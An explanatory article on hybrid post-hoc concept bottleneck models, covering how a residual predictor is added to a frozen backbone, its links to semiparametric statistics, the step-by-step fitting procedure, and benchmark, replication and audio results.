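# Hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck models: adding a residual predictor to a frozen backbone

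## What is a post-hoc concept bottleneck, and why add a residual to it?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores an input on a list of human-named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) gives an existing network this structure by replacing its last layer with an interpretable classifier on concept scores and leaving the rest unchanged. The hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a second predictor that bypasses the concepts. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced both.

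### Classifying through concepts

An ordinary neural network can classify a photograph of a skin lesion as malignant or benign by computing a probability of malignancy from the pixels, but its intermediate values have no names. Dermatologists look for visual signs such as the "blue-whitish veil", a hazy bluish area that can indicate melanoma. A concept bottleneck would score signs such as the veil, irregular streaks and an atypical pigment network, then combine the scores to classify the lesion.

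In the simplest case, the combination is a weighted sum. The model multiplies each concept score by a concept weight and adds the results to get the logit for "malignant", a raw score that a fixed formula turns into a probability. If the veil has a large positive weight, a higher veil score raises the malignant logit in every photograph by that weight times the increase in the score.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form. Each training example had an input, concept labels and a correct answer. The models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and classified bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. To convert a standard network, the researchers resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty for each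 unit whose output differed from its concept label. A radiologist who notices that an imaging artefact caused the network's "bone spur" score can then overwrite that one score and get a new grade.

All of this depends on the list of concepts. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) formally state the underlying assumption that the label is independent of the input given the concepts. Once you know the concept values, the photograph shouldn't help you predict the label any better. A concept set that fails this condition is incomplete.

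A toy problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows how a missing concept limits a classifier. The problem has three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and the label is "yes" when at least two are true. If one concept is removed, the remaining two agree half the time, which settles the label. When they disagree, the label depends entirely on the missing concept and a classifier can only guess, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one (with ties counting half), is also limited. A positive and a negative case tie only when the two known concepts disagree in both, which happens a quarter of the time, so the highest possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the true values of the two concepts scored exactly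 that.

The skin-lesion classifier has the same problem if some diagnoses depend on a sign missing from the concept list, because no choice of concept weights can recover that sign.

### Keeping the network and replacing its last layer

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had three complaints about ordinary bottlenecks. The first is that someone has to label every concept on the training images. With 112 attributes per bird, 100 photographs require 11,200 annotations. HAM10000, the skin-lesion dataset in their experiments, has no concept labels, so Koh and colleagues' method cannot be used on it.

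The second complaint is that bottlenecks lose accuracy, but the evidence for this is mixed. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks did as well as unrestricted networks on the x-rays, or slightly better. On the birds, the versions that learned their concepts separately from the species task misclassified about 24% of test images, against 17.5% for an unrestricted network. The third complaint is that the earlier work showed how to fix a single prediction but not how to repair the model as a whole.

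A post-hoc bottleneck starts from the trained network instead. The part that stays frozen, called the backbone, turns each image into an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers (typically hundreds or thousands). Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of embeddings, and the set of named directions is the concept bank. An image's score for a concept measures how far its embedding lies along that concept's direction. The images that define the directions needn't come from the training data. For the lesion classifier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from Derm7pt, a separate dermatology dataset, and then trained only a sparse linear classifier on the eight scores. Much as a dermatologist would hope, veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards "malignant", while typical networks and regular streaks counted towards "benign".

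The natural baseline for such a model is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embedding, without concepts. Both models are linear and take the same *d* numbers as input, but eight concept scores retain at most eight directions of the embedding, while the probe can use all of it. The accuracy gap between the probe and the PCBM is therefore roughly the accuracy lost by restricting the classifier to concept scores.

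A frozen backbone may not represent veils cleanly if it never had to learn about them. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read bird attributes from a standard network, the classifiers got about 9% of them wrong, compared with about 3% for their purpose-built bottlenecks. They also objected that even an accurate readout gives you no way to control the network's prediction. A PCBM does give you that control, because its final classifier takes only the concept scores as input, but each score is still only as good as the concept direction used to compute it.

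### A second path around the concepts

What should a developer do when the bank is incomplete and accuracy suffers? Adding concepts helps, but Knab and colleagues point out that very large sets fill up with redundant entries and become hard to read. A more complicated final classifier may also help, at a similar cost. PCBM-h leaves the readable part alone and adds a residual predictor, usually linear, which takes the whole embedding as its input. If *f*(*x*) is the embedding of image *x*, *f*_C(*x*) its concept scores, *g* the readable classifier and *r* the residual predictor, then

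logits(*x*) = *g*(*f*_C(*x*)) + *r*(*f*(*x*)).

The developer fits *g* first, fixes it, and only then fits *r*. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Koh and colleagues had already noted, in discussing future work, that a direct path from input to answer would compensate for an incomplete concept set. They added that nobody could then intervene cleanly on a single concept, because the direct path might use that concept too. In the lesion classifier, for example, the veil score is computed from the embedding, so the information behind that score is also available to the residual predictor. Although *r* is meant to supply signs that the bank lacks, nothing in the formula restricts it to those signs.

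The residual recovers accuracy that a strict bottleneck may lose, but the concept weights then account for only one term of a sum instead of the whole prediction. How much they explain depends on what the residual contains. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ between the PCBM and the hybrid, even though the displayed concept weights are identical.

This matters most when someone wants to change the model. A concept correction replaces a wrong concept score for one input and changes only that prediction, as when a dermatologist overrules the veil score on one patient's photograph. A weight edit changes the concept weights, so it affects the model's behaviour on every input. For example, a developer might zero the weight of "dog" for the class "table" because every table in the training photographs came with a dog.

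### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians were adding readable and unreadable parts together long before anyone did it to image classifiers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues credit semiparametric statistics, the study of models in which one part has a fixed form with a few coefficients and another part is left flexible. The standard example is the partial linear model, which Härdle, Werwatz and colleagues (2004), in *Generalized Partial Linear Models*, write as

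E(*Y* | *U*, *T*) = *U*ᵀβ + *m*(*T*).

The expected outcome is a weighted sum of the variables in *U* plus a smooth function *m* of the variables in *T*. Müller (2014), in *An Introduction to the Estimation of GPLMs and Data Examples*, applies this model to wages. The logarithm of pay depends linearly on education, with a single coefficient, and on years of experience through a curve estimated from the data, which rises and then falls.

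PCBM-h uses the same sum but skips a step in estimating it. In one standard method that Müller describes, the statistician first removes from both *Y* and *U* whatever *T* can predict, then estimates β from what remains, and only then fits *m* to the remainder *Y* − *U*ᵀβ. Removing what *T* predicts keeps the education coefficient from absorbing the effect of experience. PCBM-h fits its concept weights without this step, so the veil's weight can also absorb the effect of any unlisted sign that tends to accompany veils.

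The adjustment couldn't be put back either, because concept scores are functions of the embedding, whereas education and experience are different variables. Subtracting everything the embedding predicts about a concept score leaves zero, so there is no variation left from which to estimate β. When both parts are linear, any amount of concept weight could move into the residual predictor without changing any prediction. The data alone therefore can't determine how to divide the credit between the two parts, and the division depends on fitting the concepts first.

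Statisticians also use two-step methods that fit a simple model first and then adjust it with a flexible one. Lee, Mammen and colleagues (2020) review these methods in *Nonparametric regression with parametric help*. The flexible model is often fitted to the simple model's residuals, which is the closest match to PCBM-h. They warn that success depends heavily on the first model. In one of their simulations, the first step could fit only multiples of a sine curve. When the truth was a sine curve, the two-step method had about a third of the error of flexible smoothing on its own. When they added a straight line of slope 2 to the truth, its error was about 17 times larger than that of the flexible method. These simulations smooth curves in one variable, so the error ratios shouldn't be applied directly to image embeddings, but they show that a flexible second step doesn't automatically repair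 a bad first one.

The same construction appeared in machine learning shortly before PCBM-h. In *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020) used it to predict how long patients stay in intensive care after heart surgery. Clinicians already use risk scores built on a few familiar variables, such as age and diabetes, but hospital records contain many more. The model keeps a simple formula for the familiar variables and adds an "uninterpretable residual" computed from the rest. The residual is meant to improve accuracy, but they also suggest that experts can examine the cases where it is large to see what the simple formula is missing.

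Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to tabular data in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*. A PIE prediction is the sum of an interpretable part, made up of contributions from individual features, and a black-box term for their interactions. In their illustration, a predicted income of $150,000 consists of $40,000 for a doctorate, $80,000 for a computer science degree, $20,000 for working in California, and $10,000 from the black-box term, which can't be broken down further. They also report the variation explained by the interpretable part alone as a fraction of the variation explained by the full model. Unlike PCBM-h, PIE alternates between its two parts during training, so the interpretable part can adapt to the black box. Training also penalises the black-box term to discourage it from growing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues likewise penalised large weights in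 their residual predictor, but they left explicit limits on the residual's share to future work and suggested PIE's penalty as one way to set them.

PCBM-h also differs from joint hybrids, which train the concept part and the residual part together. Mahinpei and colleagues built one for their three-concept problem, with two units tied to named concepts and a third left free to learn the missing one. They had to train everything at once because the missing concept had no labels. The free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the two named ones, while the named units carried information about concepts other than their own. PCBM-h fixes the concept directions and weights before fitting the residual predictor, so fitting the residual cannot change them, but it does not limit what the residual learns.

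## How is the hybrid fitted, step by step?

To fit a PCBM-h, a developer builds the concept bank, computes concept scores, fits the readable classifier, and then fits the residual predictor. Each step leaves the results of earlier steps unchanged. The backbone stays frozen throughout, so the developer can compute each image's embedding once and reuse it.

Most of the numbers below come from CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the image network from CLIP-ResNet50 as the backbone for this dataset. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

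### Building the concept bank

The developer can find a concept's direction from example images. For "stripes", the developer takes 50 images with stripes and 50 without, runs them through the backbone, and trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the 100 embeddings. A linear SVM fits the flat boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes. For CIFAR-100, the example images came from BRODEN, a collection labelled with visual concepts. The resulting bank has 170 concepts, including objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness").

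With only a hundred images and an embedding of about a thousand numbers, there are fewer points than dimensions, so a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Perfect separation is therefore weak evidence that the SVM's direction represents stripes. The direction also depends partly on how heavily the SVM penalises errors. The example commands in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' released code try five values for this penalty, from 0.001 to 10. For the bird concepts, the commands use 100 samples instead of the 50 pairs reported in the paper.

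A concept direction learned on one set of images may also be wrong for another, and no later step repairs a bad direction. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the resulting error in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. If a concept such as "stripes" means the same thing in both sets, the error on the task's images is at most the sum of the error on the concept images, half of a measure of how much the two sets differ, and an allowance for limited data. They estimate the difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does this easily, the direction may be bad, but it could still be good because the true error may be well below the limit.

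The other way to build a bank requires no example images. CLIP places texts and images in the same space, so its text network's output for "stripes" can be used directly as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge. For each class, they collected the terms linked to it by five relations: what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. For example, "cat" gives "whiskers" and "sharp claws".

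This only works with a backbone that shares an embedding space with a text encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", so it suits the lesion classifier less well.

A bank of *N* concepts covers at most *N* independent directions in the embedding, and fewer if some of its vectors are combinations of others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the ResNet50 version outputs embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

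| Task | Source of the concepts | Concepts | Embedding size | Most directions the bank can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BRODEN images | 170 | 1,024 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CLIP text | 206 | 1,024 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP text | 527 | 1,024 | 51% |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects in everyday scenes) | CLIP text | 822 | 1,024 | 80% |

With the BRODEN bank, an embedding can move along at least 854 independent directions without changing any concept score. Not all of those directions help tell the classes apart, so the percentages are not shares of useful information.

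### Computing the concept scores

The second step involves no learning. If *c*ᵢ is the vector for concept *i*, the score of image *x* on that concept is

*f*_C⁽ⁱ⁾(*x*) = ⟨*f*(*x*), *c*ᵢ⟩ / ‖*c*ᵢ‖².

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the results", and ‖*c*ᵢ‖² is the squared length of the concept vector. For an embedding (3, 4) and a concept vector (2, 0), the top of the fraction is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6 and the bottom is 4, so the score is 1.5. Multiplying the concept vector by 1.5 gives (3, 0), the part of the embedding that lies along the concept. The embedding's second entry doesn't affect the score because the concept vector's second entry is 0.

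The formula treats each concept separately, although concept vectors are rarely at right angles to each other. If the vectors for "dog" and "animal" point in similar directions, moving an embedding along either one will usually raise both scores.

The formula also leaves out the SVM's intercept, the constant that sets where along the direction the boundary lies. A positive score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the SVM would classify the concept as present. PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.CAVEmbeddingToConcept*, a ready-made software layer for the same job, includes an intercept, so the sign of its score matches the prediction of the underlying concept classifier (a logistic regression instead of an SVM). Leaving out the intercept matters to someone who reads the scores one at a time, but it doesn't affect class predictions, because the next step fits its own intercepts and these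 can absorb a constant shift in any score.

### Fitting the concept weights

With the backbone and the bank both frozen, the developer now fits the readable classifier *g*. It has one weight for every pair of concept and class. For CIFAR-100 with the BRODEN bank that makes 170 × 100 = 17,000 weights, plus 100 intercepts. The fit minimises

E[ *L*(*g*(*f*_C(*x*)), *y*) ] + (λ / *NK*) · Ω(*g*), where Ω(*g*) = α‖*w*‖₁ + (1 − α)‖*w*‖₂².

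Here E is the average over training images, *y* is the correct class, *N* is the number of concepts and *K* is the number of classes. The loss *L* is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The second term, the elastic net, penalizes both the sum of the absolute values of the weights *w*, ‖*w*‖₁, and the sum of their squares, ‖*w*‖₂², and α sets the balance between the two.

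Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99 in all their experiments, so the penalty is almost entirely the absolute part. For a weight of 1, the absolute part pulls towards zero with a strength of 0.99 and the squared part with a strength of 0.02 (both multiplied by λ/*NK*). As the weight shrinks, the squared part's pull fades while the absolute part's stays the same, so a weight that barely reduces the loss ends up at exactly zero. This makes the classifier sparse, so a person can read off a short list of concepts for each class.

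The penalty strength λ determines how short the list is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose it using a held-out part of the training data. For CIFAR-100, the full multiplier λ/*NK* was 2/17,000, or about 0.00012. In the notes to their code, they call the choice "a bit tedious" because a stronger penalty makes the classifier more readable but can reduce accuracy, and they suggest looking at the concept weights to judge the trade-off. They fitted the classifier with a standard scikit-learn routine, using at most 5,000 steps.

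The result is a complete PCBM. A developer who is happy with its accuracy can stop here.

### Fitting the residual predictor

For the hybrid, the developer freezes the concept weights and intercepts as well, which leaves only the residual predictor *r* to learn. It is linear, *r*(*f*(*x*)) = *w*ᵣᵀ*f*(*x*) + *b*ᵣ. For CIFAR-100 it has 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 weights, six times as many as the concept classifier. The fit minimises the loss of the summed logits over *r* alone:

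E[ *L*(*g*(*f*_C(*x*)) + *r*(*f*(*x*)), *y*) ].

The concept logits *g*(*f*_C(*x*)) are inside the loss, but for any given image they are constants.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this "fitting the residuals", and *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes *r* as predicting the difference between the PCBM's result and the truth. That is literally correct for a model that predicts a number and minimises squared error. In a classifier, *r* is connected to the errors through the slope of the loss, not by subtracting the PCBM's result from the truth. With cross-entropy, the slope with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability of that class minus 1 if the class is correct, and just the predicted probability otherwise.

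Consider two malignant lesions in a two-class model with a single logit for "malignant". The PCBM gives the first a logit of −1 (probability 0.27) and the second a logit of 3 (probability 0.95). If *r* starts at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the summed logit has size 0.73 for the first lesion and 0.05 for the second, so it is about 15 times as large for the lesion that the PCBM got wrong. The residual predictor therefore learns mostly from the PCBM's mistakes and doubtful cases, but also a little from cases the PCBM gets confidently right.

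The reported settings are the Adam optimiser (which adapts the step size for each weight), a learning rate of 0.01, an L2 penalty of 0.01 on the residual's weights, and 10 passes through the training data. The L2 penalty, which is based on the squared weights, shrinks them without setting them to zero, so the residual predictor generally uses all 1,024 numbers in the embedding. The penalty applies equally to every direction of the embedding, including those the concept bank already covers.

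*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), an independent replication, generally confirmed the accuracy claims but had to add implementations missing from the original code.

A PCBM and the PCBM-h built from it have the same concept weights, because fitting *r* cannot change them. This would be true even if the residual predictor determined every prediction. In the released code, the script that trains the hybrid takes a saved PCBM file as input.

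For the same reason, the developer can drop *r* at any time and get back exactly the PCBM from the third step. But *r* is fitted to one particular set of concept weights, so a developer who adds a concept or changes λ should refit *r*.

### What is lost if both parts are fitted together

The word "sequential" can be confusing here because Koh and colleagues already used it differently. Their sequential bottleneck learns to predict concepts first and then the label from those concepts, while their joint bottleneck learns both at once. A PCBM is already sequential in that sense. PCBM-h adds one more stage, which fits the residual after the concept weights.

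Some later papers leave this order out. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write the residual version as one classifier applied to a single long vector, made by joining the concept scores to the embedding:

*ŷ* = softmax([*ĉ* | *a*]*W*ᵀ + *b*).

Here *ĉ* holds the concept scores, *a* is the embedding, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. They also pass each concept score through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1. The original does not do this. As in the original, the logits are a concept term plus an embedding term, because some columns of *W* multiply *ĉ* and the others multiply *a*. The fitting differs, since the use of a single matrix *W* suggests that one optimisation sets all of it.

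With linear concept scores, weight can move freely between the two parts, so the penalties decide the split. Suppose a class needs a total weight of 2 along some concept's direction, the concept vector has length 1, and both parts carry a squared penalty:

- If the penalties are equal, the cheapest split is 1 on the concept and 1 in the residual.
- If the residual's penalty is nine times heavier, the concept gets 1.8.
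- If the residual has no penalty at all, the concept gets 0.

All three models make identical predictions, yet someone reading their concept weights would conclude that the concept matters a lot in one, moderately in another, and not at all in the third. Rocchi and colleagues' sigmoid makes the exchange inexact, but it is nearly linear in the middle of its range, so most of the problem remains.

The concept weights in a PCBM-h don't have this ambiguity, because they are fitted to classify as well as possible from concept scores alone, under a stated sparsity penalty. Joint fitting loses that meaning. The concept part of a jointly fitted model was also never fitted to classify by itself, so removing the residual may leave a poor classifier. In the last of the three cases above, it would leave no contribution from that concept.

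The split between named concepts and unnamed features can shift substantially with little change in accuracy. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) used photographs of celebrities to train a linear layer to predict whether a face is "young" from named attributes and unnamed units computed by a small network. When they trained only for accuracy, many of the largest weights fell on unnamed units. When they added a penalty for relying on those units, the large weights moved to attributes such as "gray hair", and accuracy went from 84.94% to 84.75%. The unnamed units were learned, whereas PCBM-h's embedding is fixed, so the size of the shift may differ in PCBM-h.

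The concept weights can also be protected while both parts are being trained. Shang and colleagues' own model updates both parts on every batch of images, in two passes. The first pass adjusts the concept classifier using the concepts alone. The second holds that classifier fixed and adjusts the residual part using the sum, so the loss of the combined prediction never alters the concept classifier's weights. PCBM-h achieves the same thing by fitting the concept classifier first. This protection does not by itself keep the residual small. Debot and Marra tried a variant modelled on Shang and colleagues' design and found that it only slightly reduced reliance on the unnamed units.

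Joint fitting may help when the concepts are uninformative. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested jointly trained hybrids on artificial images whose concepts carried no information about the class. The hybrids did no worse than an ordinary network, apparently because they learned to give the concepts little weight. A linear PCBM-h would probably gain little from joint fitting, since its sparsity penalty already discourages weight on useless concepts and the residual predictor can correct for any that remains.

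Joint training can also prepare the residual for corrections to the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that learns the concepts and residual together, with an added loss term because the residual lets the input affect the answer without passing through the concepts. During training, the method replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, updates the residual to match, and penalises errors in the resulting prediction. PCBM-h has no such term, so its residual predictor is fitted only to the concept scores that the frozen bank produces, including incorrect ones.

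## How much of the lost accuracy does the residual recover?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the hybrid on six image tasks, and its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the original model's on all of them. The plain PCBM was up to 18 points less accurate than the original. Later results on audio were much worse, and some newer bottlenecks with no residual come closer to the original model's accuracy than the hybrid did.

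### The six original tasks

The tasks include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, COCO-Stuff, the bird photographs in CUB that Koh and colleagues used, and two collections of skin lesions, HAM10000 and ISIC. ISIC tests transfer, because the backbone was trained on HAM10000. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted new classifiers on 2,000 ISIC images and tested them on another 500, of which 100 were malignant.

The "original model" differs between tasks. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, it is a linear probe on the backbone. The hybrid's residual predictor is also a linear classifier on the same embedding, so with enough training the hybrid should match the probe whatever the concepts are. For CUB and HAM10000, the original model is a downloaded network already trained for the task, with its own last layer.

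The measure also varies by dataset, with accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, AUC for the skin-lesion tasks, and mean average precision for COCO-Stuff. Mean average precision is high when a model ranks photographs containing an object above those without it, and here it is averaged over 20 objects. The PCBM and PCBM-h figures are means over ten random seeds, with standard errors. The last column is the hybrid's gain over the PCBM, divided by the gap between the PCBM and the original model.

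| Task | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 ± 0.003 | 0.871 ± 0.001 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 ± 0.005 | 0.680 ± 0.001 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 ± 0.002 | 0.768 ± 0.010 | 93% |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 ± 0.008 | 0.610 ± 0.010 | 92% |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 ± 0.001 | 0.962 ± 0.002 | 94% |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 ± 0.012 | 0.801 ± 0.056 | 76% |

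The CIFAR results are the most reliable. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-100 test photographs, the probe classifies about 701 correctly, the PCBM 520 and the hybrid 680. The standard errors are much smaller than these differences, so it is clear that the residual helps and that the hybrid is still slightly less accurate than the probe.

The other percentages are less certain. On HAM10000 the gap is only 0.016, so with scores rounded to three decimals, the true share recovered could be anywhere from about 88% to 100%. On CUB the residual adds 0.022, but the hybrid's standard error is 0.010.

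The ISIC result is even less certain, with a gain of 0.065 and a standard error of 0.056. If that really is a standard error over ten seeds, the standard deviation across runs was about 0.18, and some of the hybrids probably did worse than the plain PCBM. The 76% figure is therefore nearly meaningless as an estimate of the residual's effect on ISIC.

On CIFAR-10, the probe misclassifies 11.2% of images and the plain PCBM 22.3%, so the bottleneck roughly doubles the error rate. The hybrid reduces it to 12.9%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the plain PCBM as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100, which seems generous given the CIFAR-10 results.

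The CUB accuracies look surprisingly low compared with that of Koh and colleagues' unrestricted network, which classified more than 80% of the birds correctly. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes this to the released PCBM code, which uses only part of the training data and does not crop the images.

CUB is also the only one of the six tasks with concept labels on its training images, so it allows a comparison with an ordinary concept bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one on the same frozen backbone, and it reached an accuracy of 0.629, higher than both the hybrid and the backbone's own classifier. It had no residual, but it needed 112 concept labels for every training image. With fewer labels it was less accurate, and it needed about 20 times as many annotations as the PCBM to reach similar accuracy.

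In all six tasks, the test images resemble the images used to fit the classifiers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran ten tests in which they changed what appeared alongside one class between training and testing. For example, every training photograph of a table might include a dog, and every test photograph of a table a cat. The residual gave no average benefit in these tests, with the PCBM scoring 0.656 and the hybrid 0.657.

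The hybrid did much better than the PCBM in some cases and much worse in others. When the animal next to a keyboard changed from a dog to a cat, the PCBM scored 0.620 and the hybrid 0.400. When tables appeared with cats instead of books, the PCBM again scored 0.620, but the hybrid scored 0.760. The test sets had only about 50 images per class, so results for single cases are noisy. In a second series of nine tests, with concepts from CLIP's text network, the hybrid scored higher, 0.642 to 0.620.

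### What a richer concept bank changes

The 170 BRODEN concepts are a poor fit for CIFAR-100, which has many fine-grained classes. Replacing them with the larger concept banks from CLIP's text network improves the PCBM's accuracy a lot but the hybrid's very little.

| Task | PCBM, BRODEN | PCBM, CLIP text | PCBM-h, BRODEN | PCBM-h, CLIP text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
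| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.768 | 0.769 |

With the better concept bank, the PCBM gains 8 points on CIFAR-100 and the hybrid gains 1.1. The residual's contribution drops from 16 points to about 9 on that task, and by roughly half on the other two. A developer who watches only the hybrid's accuracy could therefore easily miss that one bank is much better than another.

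The share of the gap closed can also be misleading here. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 85% to 75% with the richer concept bank, even though the hybrid becomes slightly more accurate. The residual recovers a smaller share because the concepts already recover much of the lost accuracy.

Adding a residual raised accuracy more than adding concepts did on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shang and colleagues enlarged the CLIP-text concept bank by following ConceptNet's links further out from each class name. On CIFAR-10, increasing the bank from 175 to 1,058 concepts raised the PCBM's accuracy from 80.4% to 82.1%, while adding a residual to the 175-concept model raised it to 87.6%. On CIFAR-100, increasing the bank from 440 to 1,175 concepts raised accuracy from 53.8% to 54.5%, while adding a residual to the 440-concept model raised it to 66.8%.

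The CIFAR-100 result is strange because the PCBM was more than 15 points behind the probe even though it had 1,175 concept vectors, more than the 1,024 numbers in the embedding. As Shang and colleagues point out, if the concept vectors cover every direction of the embedding, the scores lose no information and a linear classifier on them could do as well as the probe. Perhaps the vectors overlap so much that they leave many directions uncovered, or perhaps the information is in the scores and the sparse classifier fails to use it. In the second case, part of what the residual recovers was already in the scores, and the developer could get some of it back by loosening the sparsity penalty.

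### The replication, and a poor result on audio

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso et al., 2024), an independent replication, generally confirmed both the accuracy claims and the claim that PCBMs don't need labelled concept datasets. It could not reproduce the model-editing results.

They then tried the method on sound, using AudioCLIP, an extension of CLIP with an added network for audio. They used two datasets: UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise, and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds. For each, they built one concept bank using AudioCLIP's text network and one without it.

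| Dataset | Concept bank | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K | Text | 0.613 | 0.558 | 0.603 | 82% |
| UrbanSound8K | No text | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.462 | 25% |
| ESC-50 | Text | 0.670 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0% |
| ESC-50 | No text | 0.670 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 4% |

Only the first row looks like the image results. On ESC-50, the residual recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and the hybrids finished 26 and 39 points below the original model. In their slides, Midavaine and colleagues count the audio extension as support for the main claim, but in the paper's abstract they write only that PCBMs "may work" for audio. The ESC-50 results don't support even this weaker claim for the hybrid.

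Poor fitting could explain the audio results at least as well as a failure of the residual itself. Two hybrids on the same backbone have residuals with the same input, so if both are well fitted, they should reach similar accuracy whatever their concept banks. They differ by at most 1.1 points on the image tasks, but by 14 points on UrbanSound8K and 13 on ESC-50. ESC-50 also has only 40 recordings per class, so a residual trained with the settings from the image experiments would get few updates. The slides don't include the training settings, so this explanation is a guess.

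The baseline is also unclear, because Midavaine and colleagues call it "Original" in the slides without defining it. AudioCLIP can reach about 90% on UrbanSound8K and 97% on ESC-50 after training on those datasets, and about 69% on each without it. The reported baselines of 0.613 and 0.670 are much closer to the figures without training, so the baseline may be AudioCLIP matching recordings to class names rather than a linear probe. In that case, a well-fitted hybrid might have beaten the baseline, and the shares in the table would not be comparable with those for images.

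### How the hybrid compares with later models

Shang and colleagues used PCBM-h as a baseline for Res-CBM, their model that replaces unnamed residual directions with named concepts. PCBM-h closed 88% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100, so the main result also holds in another group's experiments. Res-CBM beat PCBM-h by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. Label-free CBM and LaBo, two bottlenecks with concepts written by language models, also slightly outperformed PCBM-h on CIFAR-100.

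Results on medical images are less consistent. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) reports that the residual raised AUC on Derm7pt from 0.813 to 0.859. On another dataset, the hybrid had lower accuracy than the PCBM (68.4% against 72.5%) but a higher F1 score (53.3 against 39.6). A high F1 score requires finding most of the positive cases without raising many false alarms. The plain PCBM may have been more accurate because it usually predicted the more common class, in which case the hybrid is the more useful classifier.

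*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) describes a model that builds a graph of concepts without concept labels. The model reached an AUC of 0.868 on Derm7pt and 0.960 on PH2, another skin-lesion dataset, beating both PCBM and PCBM-h on each. The exact margins deserve little weight, because the plain PCBM's AUC on Derm7pt is 0.730 in this comparison and 0.813 in the earlier one, a bigger difference than the residual made.

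*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the hybrid's accuracy. Its model, PCBM-ReD, takes concepts from the backbone, rebuilds each embedding from a few of them, and discards whatever they fail to rebuild, so it has no residual predictor. Gong and colleagues did not test it against PCBM-h, but they used the same type of backbone, and their linear probe has the same CIFAR accuracies as Yuksekgonul and colleagues' probe. It is therefore reasonable to compare the two models by how far each falls below its probe. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the shortfall from each group's own probe in brackets.

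| Model | Results from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM-h, BRODEN concepts | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 87.1 (1.7) | 68.0 (2.1) |
| PCBM-h, CLIP text concepts | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 87.4 (1.4) | 69.1 (1.0) |
| PCBM-h, CLIP text concepts | Shang and colleagues | 87.6 (1.0) | 66.8 (3.1) |
| Res-CBM | Shang and colleagues | 88.0 (0.6) | 67.9 (2.0) |
| PCBM-ReD | Gong and colleagues | 88.6 (0.2) | 70.0 (0.1) |

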